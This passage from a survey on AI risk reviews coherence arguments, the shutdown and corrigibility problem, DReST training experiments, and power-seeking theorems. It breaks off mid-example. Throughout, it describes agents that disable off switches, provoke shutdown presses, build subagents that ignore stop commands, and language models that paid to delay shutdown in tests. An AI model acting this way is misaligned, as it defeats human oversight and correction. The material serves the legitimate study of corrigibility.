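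### Would a capable machine remove every weakness?

The philosopher Adam Bales thinks the argument fails at several steps, but in instructive ways. Even if breaking an axiom always made an agent exploitable, he doubts that advanced AI would become immune to exploitation. Companies compete in harsh markets, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular. Companies could have dropped majority voting if such preferences were ruinous, but they haven't.

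Immunity is useful only against people who know the agent's preferences and can arrange the right trades. Someone who wants to cheat a machine can more easily lie to it. Immunity also takes effort that might do more good elsewhere, because finding the choice with the highest expected utility is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in detail. An agent with circular preferences also might not want a successor without them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that ranks A first and C last might pay to get A instead of C, which the original agent would regard as paying to be worse off.

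Bales does think it follows that development will push AI towards approximating an expected-utility maximizer, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. Defenders can reply that they never needed more than this. The commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that a very powerful AI might obey the axioms everywhere except in one situation that never comes up. No utility function would describe it exactly, but its behaviour would be just as worrying. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in his tutorial that perfect coherence takes too much computation, but that humans might be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much cleverer than they are.

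This reply is reasonable, but it turns a mathematical claim into an empirical one. How close the approximation is depends on the system and the situation, and researchers can now measure how consistent language models' choices are. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers could also build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but do not add up to any overall utility function.

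### Utility over what?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued against step 4 in 2018. Grace (2021) carefully reconstructs his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it actually makes, in exactly the circumstances in which it makes it, and 0 to anything else it might have done. Such a function can be constructed for any behaviour, so learning that a system maximizes some utility function is no reason to expect it to gather resources.

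Tim Tyler had used a wider kind of utility function in the same way in his exchange with Wei Dai. With such a function, the pizza customer was not exploited either if he values pineapple in the first minute, onion in the second and mushroom in the third, because he got what he wanted for his cent. Grace's own example is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, which does not make her the victim of a money pump.

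Defenders usually answer that Yudkowsky meant utility over states of the world, such as how many apples Alice ends up with, and not over entire histories. Shah agrees that he probably did. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds for any set of outcomes, including histories, so restricting utility to states requires a separate assumption. For example, the conclusion of the forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility* applies to anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction, and such an agent is already pursuing goals before the theorem is applied.

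Some maximizers are also useful and harmless. For example, a trading program could copy a profit-seeking trader whenever the trader's next move is legal, and otherwise do nothing. It would maximize a utility function over its own actions, and that function would give it no reason to acquire anything outside its trades. Forum writers were still making this point in 2026.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object maximizes something. He argues that modelling an object as a maximizer is only sometimes a good idea, and that when it is, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed. Nobody would predict the robot's twitches from its utility function, because writing down the function requires knowing the twitches first. This argument makes step 4 more plausible for systems that people find useful to describe by their goals,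 but it doesn't establish whether advanced AI will be such a system.

Grace's own, more ambitious defence of the argument is that Shah considers only what coherence logically implies, rather than the more interesting question of what it makes more likely. She also argues that behaviour that looks coherent from outside may not be coherent internally. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they are enjoying the view and the other because they cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but only the second is likely to move once its occupants agree.

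Her more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership provided. Some strange utility function would justify this. But if the program's goal is good gym access and low bills, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. Competition from less wasteful programs would add to the pressure.

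Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about one particular sequence of red and blue. It will also stop undoing its own work and so have more effect on the world.

This is the most persuasive form of the argument, though Grace acknowledges its limits. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently between the gambles for $1 million and $5 million. The pressure may also not apply to a system that has nothing resembling preferences. Her gym program starts with goals it pursues for its owner, so her account describes how existing goals become more consistent, but not how a system without goals would acquire them.

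### What is proved and what is assumed

Thornley's and Shah's objections reinforce each other. If utility may depend on the whole history, every agent maximizes some utility function, even one that remembers every offer it has declined. Step 1 is then trivially true, but step 4 fails. If utility may depend only on the prizes, step 4 is more plausible, but Petersen's agents are counterexamples to step 1. No version of "maximizes expected utility" discussed here makes both steps true without a further assumption about what the agent wants.

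| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Preferences that satisfy the four axioms maximize the expected value of some utility function. | Proved. |
| Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets it is sure to lose. | Proved, for an agent that bets at the odds it believes in. |
| An undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. | Proved, for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. |
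| Every agent with incomplete preferences will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. | False, by Petersen's theorem. |
| Advanced AI will have complete preferences. | Assumed. |
| Its utility will depend on the state of the world, not on its own actions or the whole history. | Assumed. |
| Self-correction, design and competition make AI systems more coherent and more goal-directed. | Plausible, with no general estimate of how strong the effect is. |

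## Can an agent be made indifferent to being switched off?

An agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to keep running, because it can seldom achieve its goal once switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. One early proposal was to change the utility function so that the agent wouldn't care whether anyone used the off switch. This is mathematically possible, but the resulting agent also doesn't care whether the switch works.

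### A correcting term

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator before betraying anyone. It would have no reason to do so if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful betrayal. The programmers can't specify that equality directly, since they may not know how much the AI values betrayal, or even what would count as betrayal. Armstrong therefore proposed to adjust the AI's utility around a single chance event X, and to wire the explosives to that event.

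Suppose the explosives go off if X = 1 and not if X = 0. For a given history up to X, let U(E₁) be the utility the agent expects if X = 1, and U(E₀) the utility it expects if X = 0. The new utility function *v* is the same as the original *u*, except in worlds where X = 1. There it is

*v* = *u* − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The subtraction removes the utility the agent expected from the explosion, and the addition replaces it with the utility the agent would have expected without one. Armstrong proved that an agent maximizing *v* makes the same decisions before X no matter how likely an explosion is.

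For example, suppose a robot expects 10 units of utility from its normal work and 2 from shutting down, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will press the off button. It can disable the button, but doing so reduces its utility by 1 unit. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot disables it. The correcting term adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the value of shutting down. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone.

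One could instead make the AI believe that the explosives will never go off. Armstrong argued against this in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum version of the proposal, because a superintelligent machine might work out that humans had tampered with its beliefs. It would still prefer to survive, so it might change the beliefs back.

### What the indifferent agent neglects

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined the idea in a simpler model. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, although most goals give it reasons not to. For the special case of a shutdown button, they wanted a utility function with five properties:

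- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximizes its normal utility function, U_N.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. A second utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If U_S rewards shutting down too little, the agent will try to prevent the press, like the robot above, and if U_S rewards it too much, the agent will try to cause one. If shutting down were worth 20 units to the robot instead of 2, leaving the button alone would be worth 13 and ensuring a press would be worth 20. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do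 harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

The correcting term balances the two cases after every possible first action *a*₁. If someone presses the button, the agent gets U_S plus

*f*(*a*₁) = E[U_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[U_S | press; *a*₁].

The agent still shuts down on command, because *f* depends only on what it did before the press and so cannot affect its choice afterwards. Soares and colleagues proved that before the press, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button. It won't use any resources to block the button or to repair a broken one.

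The same applies to the machines the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Software that stops the machines on command gives the agent 9.9 units of normal utility, while software that ignores the command gives it 10. If the machines keep running after a press, U_S is −1,000 instead of 2, but the correcting term rises from 7.9 to 1,010. The agent therefore writes the software that ignores the command, because that software gives it an expected 10 units whether or not anyone presses the button, and the software that obeys gives it only 9.9. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but say that it still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

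The agent can also have reasons to influence whether the button is pressed. In another of their examples, it gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so simply watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. It evaluates its actions as if nothing will press the button, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. It therefore values building the arm at 10. By the same reasoning, the agent would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads.

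This mistake resembles the one critics find in evidential decision theory, because the arm changes what an unpressed button is evidence of but not how the coin lands. Soares and colleagues thought the agent might avoid it by reasoning counterfactually about what its actions would change, instead of conditioning on an unpressed button. They were less hopeful about the agent's successors, because the fourth and fifth properties conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer before the button is pressed can't also make sacrifices to ensure that the systems it builds can be switched off.

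### Deferring out of uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot in the paper aims to maximize a human's utility but isn't sure what the human wants. It can carry out a plan that is worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

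A rational human stops the plan exactly when U is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might turn out either good or bad for the human.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the result with an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Rob asks because asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than the 10 he expects from booking without asking.

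The result depends on Rob learning something about the plan from Alice's answer. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that a robot certain of what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They thought not deferring was sometimes right, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can strengthen the incentive to defer by making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but this makes the robot less useful. And if the robot has another way to find out what the human wants, it may disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.

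Neth shows that a small chance of error can break the result. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If there is a probability *ε* that Alice's answer doesn't reflect her real preference, perhaps because Rob misheard or because she is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*. Once *ε* exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. If he is more confident about the hotel, a smaller error rate is enough.

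Rob is right to disregard an unreliable signal if his confidence is reasonable. But the game was meant to avoid the need to specify human preferences correctly, and Neth argues that specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. He adds that some agents would rather not learn at all, for instance if they give extra weight to the worst case and fear misleading evidence. These arguments remove the guarantee that robots will defer, though Neth accepts that they might still do so most of the time.

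Later work has changed the model of the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the encounter as a game of incomplete information. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that the irrational human in the 2017 paper minimizes her own utility. They model a human who makes ordinary mistakes, and prove that the robot stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility. Garber and colleagues (2025) found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown, according to the summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025).

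A more basic difficulty is that the robot must already be trying to maximize the human's utility. Soares and colleagues had described an agent whose goal is to maximize the "internal satisfaction" of all humans, but which is unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about how to apply the formula its programmers gave it, so it has no reason to let them correct the formula.

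### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, whose criticism of coherence arguments appeared in the previous section, proved two theorems about agents with any goals at all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the one about how an agent treats its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. If it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, it will reliably work to prevent one, and if it prefers the outcome it expects with a press, it will reliably work to cause one.

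The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent prefers better outcomes to be more probable, doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it is indifferent between, and plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. The last assumption is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

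Thornley's other theorem is that a useful agent will often have one of these preferences. In comments posted as EJT, he explains the reasoning with two plans, A and a slightly better one, A+. A useful agent prefers A+ to A. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't lack a preference between shutdown and each plan, because if it is indifferent between shutdown and A, it must prefer A+ to shutdown. An agent with complete preferences is therefore indifferent to the button only when it values the two outcomes exactly equally, which is why Soares and colleagues had to recompute their correcting term for every action. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences.

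Thorstad doubts that the theorem about the button shows much about the risk of catastrophe. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. The theorem similarly describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request gives the agent reason to think that something may be badly wrong. An agent with any respect for human wishes will also care whether it obeyed or tampered with the button, which contradicts the theorem's last assumption.

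Thornley argues that developers would find it hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that they would need to train that particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and that nobody has shown that it would be. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce an agent that satisfies its assumptions.

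### Training preferential gaps

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to give up Completeness. A trajectory is the course of an agent's life up to shutdown, and Thornley wants agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. Such an agent prefers good work to bad work if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. He proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some other conditions will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. In particular, the agent won't give anything up to change when shutdown comes.

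In a test question from experiments by Thornley's team, an AI is summarizing a legal case. Its summary will score 3 if shutdown comes early, which has a 65% chance, and 9 if shutdown comes late, which has a 35% chance. The expected score is 5.1. The AI could spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but the scores would then fall to 1 and 7. The expected score would rise to 5.5, so a score-maximizer writes the script. An agent of Thornley's kind compares the scores separately for each shutdown time, and it doesn't write the script because both scores would be lower.

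Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. The training therefore has to make it choose randomly between lengths and then do as well as possible within the chosen length. The reward scheme, called DReST, has the agent repeat a task many times. In round *i* the reward is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *c* is its score and *m* is the best possible score for that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first round. A perfect score in the second round earns about 0.95 if it chooses the long one again and 1.05 if it switches. The rounds look identical to the agent, so it can't simply alternate, and its best policy is to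 randomize.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on very simple agents that collected coins in a grid. The agents learned both behaviours. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks and tested them on new grids. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, giving the agent time to collect more coins. They trained agents for 100 million steps with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose.

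Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality, and DReST agents scored 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C). The DReST agents were also more useful on the new grids, scoring 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 (PPO) and 0.64 (A2C) for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the team suspects that randomizing protects against overfitting.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models, but later found that the order of the answer options had partly driven the results. In October 2026 they replaced those results in an update of *Towards shutdownable agents*, using larger models and shuffled options. They trained four models on 2,048 prompts, most of which offered a choice between early and late shutdown, with better or worse work at each. On 500 new prompts, DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, while models fine-tuned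 with an ordinary reward scored 0.06 or less. Because there were only a few answers per prompt, even a perfectly random model would score only about 0.90. All the models almost always chose the better work.

The questions in the harder test, like the one about the legal summary, differed from anything in the training. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model paid to delay shutdown. In the last two columns, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

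| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST taught the models something about shutdown in particular. If it had only made every answer more random, these figures would have moved towards 50%, but two of them fell below it. DReST models also still chose to influence shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the work for at least one length and harmed it for neither. But in the main test all four models still paid to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of their answers or more, whereas the agent in Thornley's theorem never does.

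Thorstad objects that a neutral agent in a grid chooses the short life half the time, even if a longer one would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. The team's measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this, because it compares the agent only with others that live equally long. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, which the team plans to test.

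The problem of successors also returns. In a reply to a reader, one of the team conceded that POST alone doesn't stop an agent from creating subagents that resist shutdown, if doing so helps it at every possible trajectory length. The researcher added that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was building, so humans would probably notice.

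### Putting obedience first

Other recent proposals have the agent rank obedience above its task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. This ranking violates the continuity axiom. Benavoli and colleagues show that such an agent can meet Thornley's requirements for a shutdown button, provided it wants to shut down only when told to. They acknowledge that this conditional preference is hard to learn from preference data.

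*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses a strict ranking and contains a proof of exact corrigibility for a single round of an off-switch game in which the players have partial information. For agents that act repeatedly and create other agents, another theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation, as long as the agent has learned each of its values accurately enough and plans well enough.

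Soares and colleagues had foreseen that an agent that gives strict priority to staying stoppable might devote enormous resources to repeatedly checking that its off switch works. They also pointed out that a safe shutdown is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it immediately abandoned the controls of its cranes, but if it first dismantles everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for days. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this by counting a shutdown problem as solved only if the human's expected utility is not negative. Its model also separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and all its subagents have actually stopped.

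*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) returns to an approach closer to Armstrong's, with a procedure that works on any goal. Cullen and colleagues describe training an agent to act as if it could reject shutdown requests without penalty, but to accept any it receives. The basic version meets every requirement on Soares and colleagues' list except the one about new agents, which requires an extension.

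Paul Christiano has suggested that developers may not need a formula. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he expects that rewarding an agent for deferring and penalizing it for avoiding shutdown during training could make corrigibility stable. That depends on whether the trained behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training, and DReST has so far had only partial success in such situations.

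## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Designers of shutdownable agents are responding to a prediction that a capable agent will resist being switched off, whatever its goals. Omohundro counted self-protection among his basic AI drives, tendencies he said will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 Bostrom restated the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that certain intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For example, more computers could help an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π.

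Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the thesis to argue that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. Several researchers have since tried to prove parts of the thesis. Their theorems show that having more options is useful for most goals, in a precise sense of "most", but this result is much weaker than Bostrom's conclusion.

### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

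Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of AI risk often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom presents the claim about pursuit as a consequence of the claim about usefulness. But Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

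Some people reply that a superintelligent machine would have to sacrifice much less to gain power. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so this reply relies on an assumption about the machine's desires, and the thesis was supposed to hold without such assumptions.

### Power as average attainable value

The best-known theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They take a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, fix the states and possible moves, and ask what the best policies for different reward functions have in common.

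They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For one reward function R, an agent's ability to achieve its goal from state *s* is V*(*s*), the most discounted reward it can expect to collect from there. Averaging this over many possible reward functions gives a first measure of power. Turner and colleagues then subtract the reward for *s* itself, since the agent has no control over where it already is. They also rescale the result so that it stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1:

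POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever. The average reward there is ½, so its power is ½. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, which has an average reward of ⅔. With three states to choose from, the average rises to ¾.

These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. For example, if the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that one state usually has more power than another without assuming a particular distribution over reward functions.

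### Counting rearrangements

The proofs take any reward function and rearrange its values among the states in every possible way. Each rearrangement counts toward whichever state or action does better under it.

For example, suppose an agent can go left and be shut down, or go right into a corridor that leads to two rooms, in either of which it can stay forever. The agent is patient, so only the reward of the state where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to the three final states. Going left is optimal in the two where the shutdown state gets the 3, and going right is optimal in the four where one of the rooms gets it. The split is the same for any three different numbers.

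With *n* rooms instead of two, there are *n* + 1 final states. If their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, there are no ties and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going right is therefore optimal with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine rooms and 99.9% for 999.

This result depends on the agent's patience. With γ = 0, it would look only one step ahead and compare the shutdown state with the corridor. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the number of rooms would make no difference.

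The general theorems cover more complicated environments, including ones with chance events, but guarantee less. They apply when swapping certain pairs of states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. Swapping the rewards of those paired states then turns any reward function that makes going left better into one that makes going right better. Each reward function that favors left is matched by a different one that favors right, so at least as many favor right as left. But the theorems don't guarantee a large difference between the two.

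In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. For most rearrangements of the rewards, a patient player should therefore avoid the ghost, even though most of these rearrangements look nothing like the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to show that the result is not true by definition. One move leads to a position from which the agent can eventually reach any of three final states. Another leads more directly to a position from which it can reach only two of them. The agent has more power in the first position (¾ against ⅔), but moving there is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. Power-seeking in this sense can also be harmless. An agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because breaking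 it would leave the agent with fewer options.

Under this definition, an agent has the power to do anything that some policy would achieve. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of power based on the best policy the agent knows. An agent that doesn't know how to reach some of the good states may gain more of this kind of power by going where there are fewer options.

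"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks give the agent only partial information. It also notes that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some rearrangements of a reward function are more likely than others. It conjectures, but does not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The paper states that its results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

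### What other theorems change

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already published a theorem about resources in 2016. As Tarsney (2025) describes their model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent distributes its resources among them at each step, which affects how much it has at the next. The model deals directly with resources, which Turner and colleagues left to a conjecture, but it needs detailed rules about how regions change and how resources produce more resources.

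Later theorems extended the counting argument. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent's policy is optimal, a limitation acknowledged in the earlier paper. They considered any decision-making process that can be "retargeted", meaning that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, redirects it towards different outcomes. The argument then counts settings of that parameter, and the process can make mistakes or learn as it goes. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied the argument to trained agents. They assumed that a trained agent has some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

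These changes make the mathematics more relevant to real systems. But a probability calculated by counting goals is informative only if the count reflects how likely training is to produce each goal.

### Dreamland

To show how much the result depends on what one counts, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. With 991 states in Dreamland and nine rooms outside, a patient agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland 99.1% of the time.

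If this prediction is right, developers can easily avoid the danger by offering their agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states isn't a good guide to what it will do. But then we can't infer much about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. Thorstad sympathizes with this second answer, which is the more plausible one. On this answer, the theorem is still true but is a poor basis for predicting what agents will do.

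He makes the same point about permutations with an everyday example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, helping her would be best under only a quarter of the rearrangements, but having more ways to harm her doesn't make him more likely to do it. Similarly, a machine trained on reasonably good data might be unlikely to end up with most of the rearranged goals.

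It is an empirical question how unlikely this is. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every human tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a system can understand that an instruction has unstated limits, but a model's answer is weak evidence of how it will act.

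Thorstad's remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying to. In the theorem, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that for a goal such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources would fill part of this gap, but an agent that likes to keep its options open might also lose some by getting rid of humans, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

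### Agents with random desires

Gallow avoids Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards and asks what an agent he calls Sia would do if her desires were a random sample from all possible desires. Her desires can be about anything, including how she gets to an outcome. For example, she might want to keep calculating π without interruption, and so not want to stop and conquer the world first.

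Gallow proves that, in any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts to the other, even if one would bring her resources or save her life. When she has three or more acts to choose from, however, some may be more likely than others to be her favourite.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known outcome and another leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The second act's value is the average of the four outcomes' values, so it varies only half as much as the first's if Sia's desires for the outcomes are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses the most certain of three acts about 38% of the time and the least certain about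 29%.

This bias doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. Sia can't easily predict what she would do after making herself smarter, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance.

In decisions with several stages, Sia also tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she does best by refusing the first. The calculation is the same as for the agent in the corridor, with one final state on one side and nine on the other.

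But an agent that prefers more choices may still risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

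Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false but contains some truth. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". For example, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say either.

Tarsney thinks that for the first superintelligent agent, even a 50% chance of power-seeking would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it is more informative to ask how often an agent would seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and failure would leave it much worse off. Knowing only that the agent's goals are random is not enough to answer that question.

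### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and has a random utility function over a finite set of outcomes. Any utility function is possible except one that is indifferent between all outcomes, and no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable. In each position it could be in, the agent can choose from a certain set of lotteries.

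Tarsney proves that an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers every lottery the other offers and more. He proves a stronger result for cases where the better position extends the available lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever it wants. The agent is then practically certain to choose the better position, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

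These proofs rely on the fact that an agent is never worse off when it can do everything it could do before, and more. They don't depend on counting states, so Dreamland doesn't undermine them. However many sheep-counting states Dreamland has, it doesn't offer the lotteries available outside, so it doesn't give the agent more power under this definition.

Survival roughly fits the definition, because a living agent can usually produce the same result as its death by doing nothing. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power fit less neatly. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit the definition, because almost every choice rules something out.

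To cover more cases, he also compares positions after rearranging the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. But he proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

The proof uses two positions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/9. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others with 1/12.

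- An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the other 0. The first position is worth 1 to it, because it can rule out the only bad outcome. The second is worth 11/12.
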